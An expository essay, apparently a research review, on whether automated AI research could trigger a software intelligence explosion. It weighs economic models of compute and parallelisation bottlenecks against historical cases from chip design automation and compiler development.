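Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages. Sceptics had borrowed a value of $\rho$ of about −0.4 from American manufacturing. Applied to AI research, that value implies that even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most about six. Davidson finds any limit below ten implausible because such researchers could remove mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and learn more from small tests, which have no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

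The manufacturing figures also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. This supports the point that quality matters, but the guesses are about human researchers, and none of the respondents had ever seen such a company.

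Davidson also points out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, the company can run twice as many experiments with it on the same hardware. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles both labour and experiments. In the CES function, this doubles research effort whatever the value of $\rho$, so the ceiling would rise as fast as the software improved.

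This argument works only if experiments can stay the same size. If they must grow with the largest models, more efficient software doesn't increase their number, because the company uses the savings to train bigger models. Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments have already become scarcer. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, and software progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a very tight limit, but it doesn't rule out a looser one, because the number of researchers was also growing quickly and may have made up for the shortage of experiments.

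Davidson concludes that $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The ceiling would then be at least 32 times today's pace. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

### Compute growth since AlexNet

Another objection is that almost all the evidence about $r$ in modern AI comes from a period when computing power grew rapidly. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which multiplies it by between one million and ten million over a decade. As Eth and Davidson acknowledge, researchers may have kept finding easy improvements because each new scale let them try things that nobody could have tried before. If compute stops growing, the easy improvements might run out.

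In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether better algorithms help equally at every scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team found that pre-training algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 8-fold and 98-fold. The transformer is one cause of the gap, because it helps much more in large training runs than in small ones.

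Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. Let $T$ be training compute and $C$ the capability of the finished model:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising $A$ from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms. Someone who had measured only the first increase would greatly overestimate the gain from the second. Real algorithms depend less sharply on scale, but any dependence means that some of the progress credited to software came from chips. Estimates of $r$ would then be too high for a company whose compute is fixed.

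However, companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of them, as academic researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement may still be possible if research shifts toward such algorithms. Nobody knows how much that search would find, because no leading company has had to conduct it.

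Researchers can also learn about large models from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But automated researchers would most often need to find out whether a new design works at all, which is harder than predicting how a known design will behave when it gets bigger.

### Limits on parallel work

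The basic equation allows for duplicated effort but doesn't limit how many researchers can be useful at once. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, ten thousand times as many researchers make progress a hundred times faster, and with enough researchers a decade of progress would take five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, could not do that, because they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

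Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds the missing limit. Researchers can work in parallel only if they have ways to divide a problem into useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls these ways "parallelization technology". Software that coordinates a team of agents is an example. So is an accurate simulator of a factory, which lets engineers test many changes at once without stopping the production line. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort or the technology for using it in parallel. There are three cases:

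- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, it causes no delay. The earlier result stands, and progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't make it accelerate indefinitely.

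A value of $r$ above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in this model. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion. In the past, a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so there is little data on what happens when coordination is the greater constraint.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. They can share code and experiment records without years of training, which could bring a large one-time gain. But their similarity is a weakness, as Lambert observed of today's agents. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Models could eventually become more varied than human teams, but they are much less varied today.

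Even perfectly coordinated researchers have to wait for training runs, which can take three months or more. Each step of a run depends on the one before it, so extra chips let a company do more runs at once but cannot always make a single run finish sooner. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that runs of a fixed length would rule out a mathematical singularity. Progress could still accelerate as long as each generation brought a larger improvement than the last.

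Eth and Davidson think companies could shorten training runs. If a run takes two months and researchers then make training 30 times more efficient, the company could use a tenfold gain for a more capable model and the remaining threefold to finish the next run in 20 days. If each run were three times shorter than the last, all the runs together would take three months. But at the current rate of about threefold a year, a 30-fold gain takes around three years. Automated researchers would have to achieve one before each new run, within months at first and soon within days. Shortening runs this way therefore requires much of the acceleration that it is supposed to make possible.

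A company could avoid full training runs for a while by repeatedly improving the same model with further training. Chan and colleagues mention this option, but say it is unclear how far it can go and that there is no direct evidence on how much the time spent on training would slow progress.

### Weak links

Full automation is a strong assumption. In a weak-link model, research consists of many tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another, so the slowest ones limit the overall pace. The CES function can describe this too. If AI does most tasks at unlimited speed while people do the remaining share $s$ at their old pace, research as a whole can become at most $s^{1/\rho}$ times faster.

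If people keep a tenth of the tasks and $\rho$ is −1, the limit is 10 times, as in Amdahl's law. If $\rho$ is −0.25, the limit is 10,000 times. How much the last tenth of tasks matters therefore depends heavily on how well abundant work on the other tasks can substitute for work on those. The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks.

This is why the pace of automation matters so much in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper finds that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Unlike the thought experiment with fixed chips, the model lets economic growth pay for further research. The result depends on how quickly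 the remaining tasks are automated, though, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or for how long.

Cunningham and colleagues show how a weak link could produce a false alarm. Suppose that an AI system depends on two algorithms and that AI can improve only one of them. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be their efficiencies. If the computing costs of the two add together, overall efficiency is

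$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If both algorithms start with an efficiency of 1, $A$ is 0.5. Making the second algorithm ten times more efficient raises $A$ to 0.91, but no further improvement to it can raise $A$ above 1. Progress would speed up and then stall until someone improved the first algorithm. Progress can also stall because an algorithm reaches its natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

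They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and least in designing new architectures. Similarly, AI could get much better at improving algorithms without getting equally good at messier work elsewhere. A company's measured software efficiency would then improve faster, but the systems it sold might improve at nearly the old pace.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

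Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value of $\rho$. They ask instead how much a better model actually adds to research effort, whatever the bottlenecks happen to be. They measure model quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

where $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point. The figure of 6.5 comes from the relation between training compute and ECI scores. It implies that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With $r$ equal to 1, those points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which requires about 15% more effort per point. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

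Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score has increased engineers' productivity by at most about 9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 16 points below Opus 4.8, and at that time the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their productivity, which would make the true figure lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones did.

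The conclusion is sensitive to $r$. With Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of 1.9 in place of 1, the threshold falls to about 8%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. That estimate comes from counting papers and doesn't account for fixed compute, so it is probably too high here. Still, the answer changes within the range of published estimates, so the calculation can't settle whether the loop is already self-sustaining. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the researchers behind the calculation call it "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

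### Applying past data to automated research

The formula that gives $r$ from two growth rates works only while software improves at a steady pace, so it would become unreliable just as automation began to change that pace. The growth of research effort may already have changed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and estimates based on data up to 2025 don't include this change.

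Existing estimates of $r$ for AI also use the cost of *training* a model, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the cost of *running* one. More efficient training can produce smarter researchers instead of more of them, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in intelligence is equivalent to. A million mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would. In that case, economic models that only count researchers would underestimate what better AI can do.

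The most serious difficulty is that no AI company has yet changed its mix of labour and compute in the way the thought experiment requires. At OpenAI, compute grew faster than staff between 2022 and 2025, so compute per researcher grew about 1.6-fold each year. Automating research on fixed chips would instead raise the number of researchers perhaps a thousandfold and shrink the compute for each one's experiments accordingly. Applying the CES function to that situation means extrapolating far beyond the data. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments that would deliberately vary researchers' compute budgets.

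## Chip design, where computers have long helped to design computers

No AI company has run the experiment that the economic models describe, but chip designers have been doing something similar for about fifty years. They use electronic design automation (EDA) software that runs on earlier chips, so each generation of chips helps to design the next. If faster tools were enough to make progress accelerate, chip design is one of the places where that would most likely have happened.

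### From drawings to written descriptions

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. Some layers cross to form transistors, which are tiny switches, and others form the wires between transistors. In the early 1970s engineers drew all the patterns by hand. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, few enough for a small team to draw. By the 1990s chips had too many transistors to draw by hand. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) describes a one-page plot of a corner of a chip, showing an area a quarter of a millimetre across. The whole chip would have filled 6,400 such pages.

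Engineers built libraries of standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for simple logic functions ("gates"), and automatic placement and routing programs decided where each cell should go and how the wires should run. People still had to choose the gates until logic synthesis, which spread from the late 1980s, automated that too. The engineer now writes a description of how data should move and change at each tick of the chip's clock, and a program works out a network of gates that does it, much as a compiler turns a program into machine instructions.

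The next big change was to design less of each chip, by building it out of large blocks that companies had already used elsewhere or bought from other firms. ITRS's *Design* (2011), a chapter of the roadmap that the world's chip companies drew up together, estimates how much each change helped. Its figures, from the research firm Gartner Dataquest, are the number of gates that an average engineer could fully design in a year.

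| Year | Change | Gates per engineer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point, with written descriptions | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Design teams do their own automatic placement and routing | 5,550 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from description to layout | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | One set of tools from synthesis to layout | 91,000 |
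| 2003 | One set of tools for checking | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Descriptions at a more abstract level | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processors on one chip | 1,200,000 |

Productivity rose 300-fold. The three reuse steps multiply to a factor of about 18 and everything else to about 16, so roughly half of the improvement came from reusing designs. The last row is also largely copying.

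Chip design productivity grew at a nearly constant rate, by about 33% a year from 1990 to 2001 and about 29% a year over the next ten years, even though the computers running the design tools became far faster. These estimates are rough (a Japanese working group put the 1999 figure for newly designed logic six times higher), but they suggest steady exponential growth, with no sign that faster computers accelerated it.

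### The productivity gap

In the 1990s many people in the industry expected design to fall far behind the growing complexity of chips. William Spencer of SEMATECH, the American chip industry's research consortium, described a "design productivity crisis" in which chip complexity grew by about 60% a year and designers' productivity by only about 20%. At those rates, complexity would grow 110-fold in ten years and productivity about 6-fold, so a team would need to be 18 times as large to use all the transistors available. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) gives the rates in SEMATECH's warning as 40% and 20%, which would make the team about five times as large after ten years.

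But the industry never felt the effects, as Foster's title suggests. Manufacturers kept adding transistors, and designers kept using them. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon, about 90 million times as many as the 4004.

The ITRS roadmap's example for 2011, a portable-device chip with 48.9 million gates, gives an idea of how much work the new methods saved. Designing it would have taken about 12,000 engineer-years at 1990 productivity, but took about 41 at 2009 productivity. ITRS puts the cost of designing the hardware at $25.7 million, against $7.7 billion without the improvements made since 1993. This 300-fold difference is the same rise in productivity expressed in dollars, so it isn't separate evidence, though people in the industry like to quote it. Without the improvements, companies would have made a simpler chip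 rather than pay $7.7 billion to design this one.

Transistor counts exaggerate what the industry achieved. The roadmap mentions a "Law of Observed Functionality", notorious in consumer electronics, which says that a product's usefulness grows linearly while its number of transistors grows exponentially. Filling a chip with copies of one processor uses many transistors and closes the measured productivity gap, whether or not customers gain much from the extra copies.

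### Verification

Designers still had to verify these chips, which means checking before manufacture that a design does what its specification requires. Engineers simulate the design on huge numbers of inputs, and for some parts they can prove that no input will give a wrong result. Mistakes are expensive because nobody can change a chip's transistors after manufacture. If the first chips have a serious fault, the company has to correct the design, pay for new masks (the stencils that print the layers) and wait weeks for another batch. The industry calls this a respin.

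The difficulty of checking a chip grows faster than the difficulty of designing it because the chip's parts interact. Two blocks with a thousand possible states each can have a million combined states. Reusing a block saves the work of designing it, but engineers still have to check how it interacts with the rest of the new chip.

The work accordingly moved to verification. ITRS's *Design* (2001) reported that microprocessor teams already had twice as many verification engineers as design engineers. Ten years later the roadmap called verification a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions". The best later figures come from a survey that Siemens, which sells verification tools, runs with the Wilson Research Group. According to Siemens' *Part 8* (2022), demand for design engineers grew by 2.7% a year between 2007 and 2022, to about 1.5 times its initial level, while demand for verification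 engineers grew by 6.2% a year, to about 2.5 times. By 2022 projects had on average about as many verification engineers as design engineers, though a ratio of five to one was not unusual for processors. Design engineers also spent 49% of their time on verification.

Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that verification took roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule. Only 5% of its respondents who worked on custom chips reported that their chip was ready for production after its first manufacture, down from 14.4% in 2024, which was already the lowest in more than twenty years of records.

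The size of that fall is uncertain. Only 320 of the 604 participants worked on custom chips, so 5% is about 16 people. Siemens also changed how it recruited participants in 2024, and its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against direct comparison with earlier rounds. The 2026 sample includes many people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially hard to check. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that carmakers and cloud companies new to chip design had particular trouble in 2024. A chip that needs a respin usually still reaches the market, but later and at greater cost.

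Verification takes half of project time, so by Amdahl's law even instant design could at most double a project's speed. But chips have become vastly more complex, and if verification had not improved along with design, it would now take up nearly the whole project. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) makes a similar point about first-time success, which stayed within a fairly stable range for most of the past 20 years. Verification became the bottleneck and then got much better, though this took many more people. The worry in 2026 is that faults increasingly come from interactions between hardware and software, so a product can fail even when every block passes its own tests.

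### DARPA's comparison with cars and aircraft

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme called Adaptive Vehicle Make that aimed to develop complex vehicles at least five times faster. The programme's manager, Paul Eremenko, told RF Globalnet (2010) that it aimed to replicate the chip industry's success in handling complexity by designing at higher levels of abstraction.

In *Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM)*, Eremenko and Wiedenman (2011) plotted the months needed for design, integration and testing against complexity. On their chart, aerospace projects take much longer as they become more complex, while chip projects take about the same time. They also put cost growth at 8–12% a year for aerospace systems, 4% for cars and about zero for chips.

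The chart is better as an illustration than as a measurement. It defines complexity as the number of parts plus the number of lines of code, and it counts every transistor as a part. But most transistors on a chip belong to copies of a few standard cells. In the same slides, DARPA estimates that a fighting vehicle has at least 30,000 parts, up to 15,500 of them different. A vehicle with 30,000 parts therefore needs far more separate design decisions than a chip with 30,000 transistors. Some of the points on the chart are also goals for future projects.

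The flat cost line for chip design is also doubtful. The roadmap's estimated cost of designing a chip for a portable device, excluding software, rose from $15 million in 2001 to $25.7 million in 2011, about 5.5% a year. DARPA's *CRAFT* describes custom chips that cost up to $100 million and take more than two years to design.

Tate's *Acquisition Cycle Time* (2016) offers a check on the chart's aerospace line. It found no upward trend in development times after the late 1980s among about 100 American weapons projects. The median stayed at around eight years, and only the most expensive projects were taking longer. This doesn't contradict the chart's earlier decades, and Tate agrees that complex systems take longer to build. In one study Tate cites, nearly all the failed space probes were ones NASA had tried to develop faster than their complexity allowed. So complexity probably does add more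 time to aerospace engineering than to chip design, as the chart shows, but the chart's slopes shouldn't be taken literally.

The difference has a physical cause. The parts of a vehicle heat, shake and electrically disturb each other, so an engineer can't design one part without considering the others. Chip designers could mostly treat a gate as a perfect logical object and ignore its physics. This was becoming less true by 2001, when the ITRS listed electrical noise, leakage and variation between transistors among the effects that designers could no longer ignore.

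DARPA's engineers tried to get round the problem with detailed computer models of every component. DARPA had originally planned to finish with a complete amphibious fighting vehicle. According to its *Adaptive Vehicle Make Overview*, the engineers used the tools to design a test rig for a vehicle's drivetrain and chassis, which DARPA then built. Space Daily's *DARPA's Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM)* (2014) reported that the agency began handing the technology over to a manufacturing institute in early 2014, citing strong early results. Because a test rig is a much easier case than a complete vehicle, the programme did not establish that the chip industry's methods could make vehicle development five times faster.

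### AlphaChip

The best-known use of modern AI in chip design is AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in Nature in 2021. It does floorplanning, which means deciding where a chip's large blocks, such as memories, should go. A neural network places the blocks one at a time on a grid, and another program then fills in the small cells around them. The system scores the finished layout on estimated wire length and crowding, and the network learns from the score. Google's researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those human experts took months to make.

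Other researchers disputed this. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, including the chip design specialist Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method from the published description and code. They found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones, generally did better. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the group had skipped pre-training, in which the network practises on other chips first, and had used much less computing power. These objections are serious because learning from earlier chips was supposed to be the method's main advantage. But outsiders couldn't repeat the original test, since it used Google's confidential designs.

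Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its own AI chips. For Trillium, it reported layouts for 25 blocks with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in its engineers' layouts. This is decent evidence that the tool is useful to Google, though the best conventional software might have done equally well. Floorplanning is also only one step in chip design. Shorter wires make a chip a little faster or more efficient, but they don't reduce the verification team's work.

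### AI tools in 2026

Companies that sell chip design software expect much more from AI. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* reports a talk by Anirudh Devgan, the head of one such company, Cadence. He said that three earlier changes in design methods had each brought a roughly tenfold gain, and he predicted about a hundredfold gain from AI.

AI is already common in verification, and Siemens has added agents to its own verification tools. In the company's survey, *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants said they used AI beyond trials, most often to find the causes of faults, write tests and analyse how much of a design the tests had covered. But only 9.0% described AI as broadly integrated across their verification work, and the survey's definition of AI includes older machine learning and optimisation methods. The main obstacles, which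 did not include cost, were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results.

Survey participants reported higher productivity and faster debugging, but the survey also found the lowest rate of first-time success on record. AI may well have prevented an even worse result, and the survey can't separate AI's effect from that of the growing difficulty of the chips. The gains engineers notice in individual tasks have not yet appeared as a higher rate of first-time success, the outcome that matters most to a project.

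*When Classical Architecture Design Loops Break* (2026), a Harvard textbook chapter, argues that the scarce resource in processor design is trustworthy feedback on ideas, and that AI which only proposes more designs makes the shortage worse. For example, a quick estimate may favour a design that a slower, more accurate simulation would reject.

Faster checking helps, but checking a design is still far slower than running the finished chip. Siemens (2026) announced in April that its equipment had let Nvidia run trillions of clock cycles of a chip design within days, before manufacture, which was an advance in verification. A finished chip running at two billion cycles a second completes a trillion cycles in a little over eight minutes.

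### How far the parallel goes

Like the cotton trade, chip design is a mixed case. Automation moved the bottleneck from drawing to logic and then to verification, and engineers kept most of the gain each time. But the tools did not make progress accelerate, partly because designers could use only as many transistors as factories could print, and factories became much more expensive. Intel built its first factory for less than $5 million in 1970, while Spencer and Seitz expected a new one to cost about $2 billion by 2000. Computing power may limit AI research in a similar way.

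AI research lacks some of the advantages that chip designers had. Verification engineers can compare a chip with its specification, but AI researchers have no specification they can use to check whether a new training method will produce a more capable model. Reuse will also be harder, because although an AI company can reuse training code and data, it has no reliable way to move one skill from a trained model to another without affecting the rest. This difference is substantial, since reuse accounted for about half of the productivity gain in chip design.

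However, mistakes are usually cheaper in AI research than in chip design. A failed small experiment uses some computing time, and a company can correct many faults in a finished model with further training. Only the largest training runs resemble sending a chip to the factory, in that a mistake can be expensive.

The most important difference is that an AI system that can do research might invent the next method itself. In chip design, faster chips made synthesis programs run faster, but people invented logic synthesis, worked out how to reuse blocks and wrote each new generation of tools. This history is therefore good evidence about what happens when machines take over the execution of engineering work, but much weaker evidence about what happens if they also take over inventing better tools.

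## Programming languages and compilers

Programmers have been automating their own work since the 1950s. One of their main tools is the compiler, a program that translates other programs from a language that suits people into instructions that a machine carries out. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can translate its own code. Compilers have been able to do this for decades without runaway improvement, so applying a technology to itself is not enough to make it improve that way.

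### FORTRAN

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote machine instructions themselves, often in assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that a computing centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on its computer, and that finding errors took between a quarter and half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging therefore accounted for up to three quarters of their combined cost.

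Existing "automatic programming" systems made the computer run five or ten times slower. Experience with them convinced programmers that nobody could automate efficient programming, which they regarded as a creative art. Better hardware then made the problem harder. Older machines had spent most of their time on floating-point arithmetic (calculations with fractional numbers), so inefficient translation hardly mattered. IBM's new 704 computer did this arithmetic about ten times faster, so inefficient translation would now have been the main cause of delay.

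John Backus led an IBM team that spent two and a half years writing a compiler for the company's 704 computer. Its language, FORTRAN, let scientists write formulas much as they would in mathematics. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) hoped to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. They describe a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 machine instructions, which the programmer estimated might have taken three days to code by hand.

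The team admitted that an example chosen by a system's designers is seldom a good measure of the system. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, had better evidence after a year of use. One statement produced 7 instructions on average, not counting ready-made subroutines, compared with about 21 in the team's example. A contract programming company's careful records showed that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as without it. Programming and debugging had usually made up half to three quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so by Amdahl's law the total cost fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3.

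That figure leaves out programs that nobody would have written by hand. One group was using FORTRAN to write a geometry theorem prover that they expected to reach about 16,000 instructions. Some people doing such work thought it would have been virtually impossible if they had also had to handle the details of the machine.

### Compilers that compile themselves

In the early 1960s, Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote a compiler for the language LISP in LISP. They first ran it with an interpreter, which runs a program without translating it beforehand, and used it to compile its own code. *The First Lisp Compiler* quotes their description of it as the first compiler to compile itself in this way. Many compilers now compile themselves.

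An optimising compiler also makes the programs it translates run faster. It can translate its own code too, but each new optimisation speeds up the compiler only once. Suppose engineers add an optimisation to a compiler's code and translate that code with the old compiler. The resulting compiler can apply the optimisation to other programs, but its own machine instructions were produced without it. When it translates its own code, it produces a faster compiler. Translating the code again with that faster compiler changes nothing, because the same code and the same translation rules give the same machine instructions.

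GCC's engineers test this widely used free compiler by having it compile itself. The standard procedure builds the compiler three times and compares the last two builds. If they differ, the compiler has normally translated itself incorrectly.

*Recursion Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) mentions an exception. A compiler might have so many possible optimisations to try that it runs out of time. A faster version would have time to try more of them, so it could speed itself up again. But the loop would probably be weak, like the one in the example for Naam's estimate. If the first round made the compiler 20% faster, for example, the total gain might never exceed 25%.

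Compilers have improved a great deal since 1957 because people kept inventing optimisations and adding them. Compiling a compiler with itself applies each new optimisation to the compiler's own code, but brings no further improvement until someone invents another. A faster compiler saves its developers some waiting, but it doesn't help them find new optimisations.

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer to supplying its own ideas. It solved problems with rules of thumb, and it could rewrite these rules, including the ones it used for rewriting. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a person before. But its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and it eventually got stuck, even though Lenat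 had helped by removing some of its rules.

Yudkowsky thinks EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. If so, letting a program change its own methods is of little use unless it can find good changes. A reader of his essay objected that looking at one program at a time is too narrow, because better computers help people write better software, which helps them build better computers. That larger loop has kept going for decades, but people were supplying the ideas.

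### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting compared how quickly compilers and hardware make programs faster. He assumed that optimisation makes programs about 4 times faster and that researchers took about 36 years to achieve this, which means compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. Hardware was doubling it about every 18 *months*. The compiler estimate, known as Proebsting's law, is partly a joke, and he chose the round numbers to produce the matching 18.

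*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) tested the law by running standard programs with and without compiler optimisation. On average, optimisation made ordinary programs 3.3 times faster and scientific ones 8.1 times faster. Spread over 45 years of research, these gains are roughly 3% and 5% a year, compared with about 60% a year for hardware. If Proebsting's law and the hardware trend both held for 25 years, a program would run about 2.5 times slower with a 25-year-old compiler and almost 80,000 times slower on a 25-year-old computer.

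The test probably understates what compilers achieved, because a modern compiler produces fairly good code even with optimisation switched off. *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) adds that some optimisations eventually move into the hardware, and the gains are then credited to the hardware. But progress may have slowed since. A blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compared versions of the LLVM compiler from 2010 and 2020 on one carefully tuned graphics library. Code from the newer version mostly ran 10–20% faster but took about twice as long to compile.

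These rates are a poor guide to AI software. Its efficiency roughly tripled each year in the OpenAI figures that Ho and Whitfill used. A compiler has to preserve what a program does, whereas AI researchers can replace the whole method.

Measurements of running speed also leave out the main benefit of optimisation, which was to make convenient languages fast enough to be practical. Backus believed that few people would have accepted FORTRAN if its programs had run only half as fast as handwritten ones. The largest gain was in programmers' time, and Proebsting suggested that researchers concentrate on that.

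### Brooks's nine tenths

Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that programmers' time would be hard to reduce much further, and predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

Brooks divided the difficulty of software into *accidental* complexity, which comes from the tools, and *essential* complexity, which comes from the problem. Assembly language adds accidental complexity because programmers must keep track of where the machine stores each number, whatever the program is for. The tax rules and exceptions that a payroll program has to handle are essential complexity, because a better language won't make them simpler. Brooks thought large programs were especially complex because nearly all their parts are different. When programmers notice two similar parts, they combine them into one, whereas a chip may contain thousands of copies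 of the same cell.

If accidental work is a share $a$ of all effort, then removing it completely makes programmers more productive by a factor of at most

$$S_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

By Amdahl's law, a tool that removes only accidental work can bring at most a fivefold gain if such work takes up 80% of the effort, and at most a tenfold gain if it takes up 90%. A gain of more than tenfold would require accidental work to take up more than 90% of the effort, and in 1986 Brooks doubted that it still did.

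It may have come close in the 1950s. According to Brooks, most observers thought that high-level languages such as FORTRAN had made programmers at least five times as productive, which would mean that at least 80% of the earlier work was accidental. The FORTRAN team also observed that making a general plan was often a small job compared with coding it for the machine. But the same work can be eliminated only once. If a 100-hour job included 80 hours of accidental work, a perfect language would leave 20 hours. Even if half of those 20 hours were accidental in some other way, removing them would only double productivity.

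The arithmetic is sound, but Brooks didn't measure the accidental share in 1986. He said he believed that conceptual work took most of the time by then.

### Libraries and other objections

*Complexity is the ceiling*, a 2026 article in The Next Web by an engineer who leads AI work at a legal-research company, judges that later decades largely proved Brooks right, but it gives no productivity figures. *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) quotes a more optimistic rule of thumb, that programmers' productivity doubles every six years. Even at that rate, productivity would grow only about threefold in a decade, from all developments together. The post also suggests that progress is hard to see because people expect more of programmers as they become able to build more sophisticated software.

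Reusing existing software is harder to fit into the arithmetic. A team that uses a library saves essential work as well as accidental work, because someone else has already decided what that part of the program must do and how. If existing libraries cover 95% of a project, and the rest takes a proportionate amount of effort, the team does a twentieth of the work, even if none of the work it avoided was accidental.

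Brooks recommended buying software instead of building it. A $100,000 program cost about as much as one programmer for a year, and each additional user shared the cost of development. He called the mass market for software the most profound long-term trend in the field. For common tasks, reuse may well have saved far more than nine tenths of the work. Such savings don't refute his prediction, which was about a single development within ten years, but they show that productivity can rise by more than removing accidental work would allow.

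Reuse also required customers to change their procedures. Brooks recalls that in 1960 a company buying a $2 million computer might spend $250,000 on a payroll program written to suit its own procedures. Buyers of $50,000 computers in the 1980s could not afford that, so they adapted their procedures to the programs on sale. Some complexity that had seemed essential disappeared once it became too expensive to keep. But reuse does not help AI researchers when they need a training method that nobody has invented yet.

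Another objection is that it may be hard to tell accidental work from essential work before someone automates it. Programmers in 1954 thought that writing efficient machine code required human inventiveness. Thirty years later, Brooks counted most of that work as accidental. Anyone who had applied his formula in 1954, using programmers' opinions about which work was creative, would have greatly underestimated FORTRAN. Researchers who now list the parts of their job that need human judgement could be making the same mistake.

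The formula also holds only if removing accidental work leaves the essential work unchanged. But Brooks argued that clients can't say exactly what they need until they have tried some versions of a program, so he recommended building quick prototypes. Better coding tools can therefore reduce essential work indirectly, because a team that writes code faster can build more prototypes and may find out sooner what the client wants.

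### Tools that work on specification and design

In 1986, Brooks did not expect artificial intelligence to bring a tenfold gain. He wrote that the hard part of building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it". The AI he considered included speech recognition and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. He thought expert systems could give useful advice, such as which tests to run, but he couldn't see how a program could generate ordinary software from a statement of the problem.

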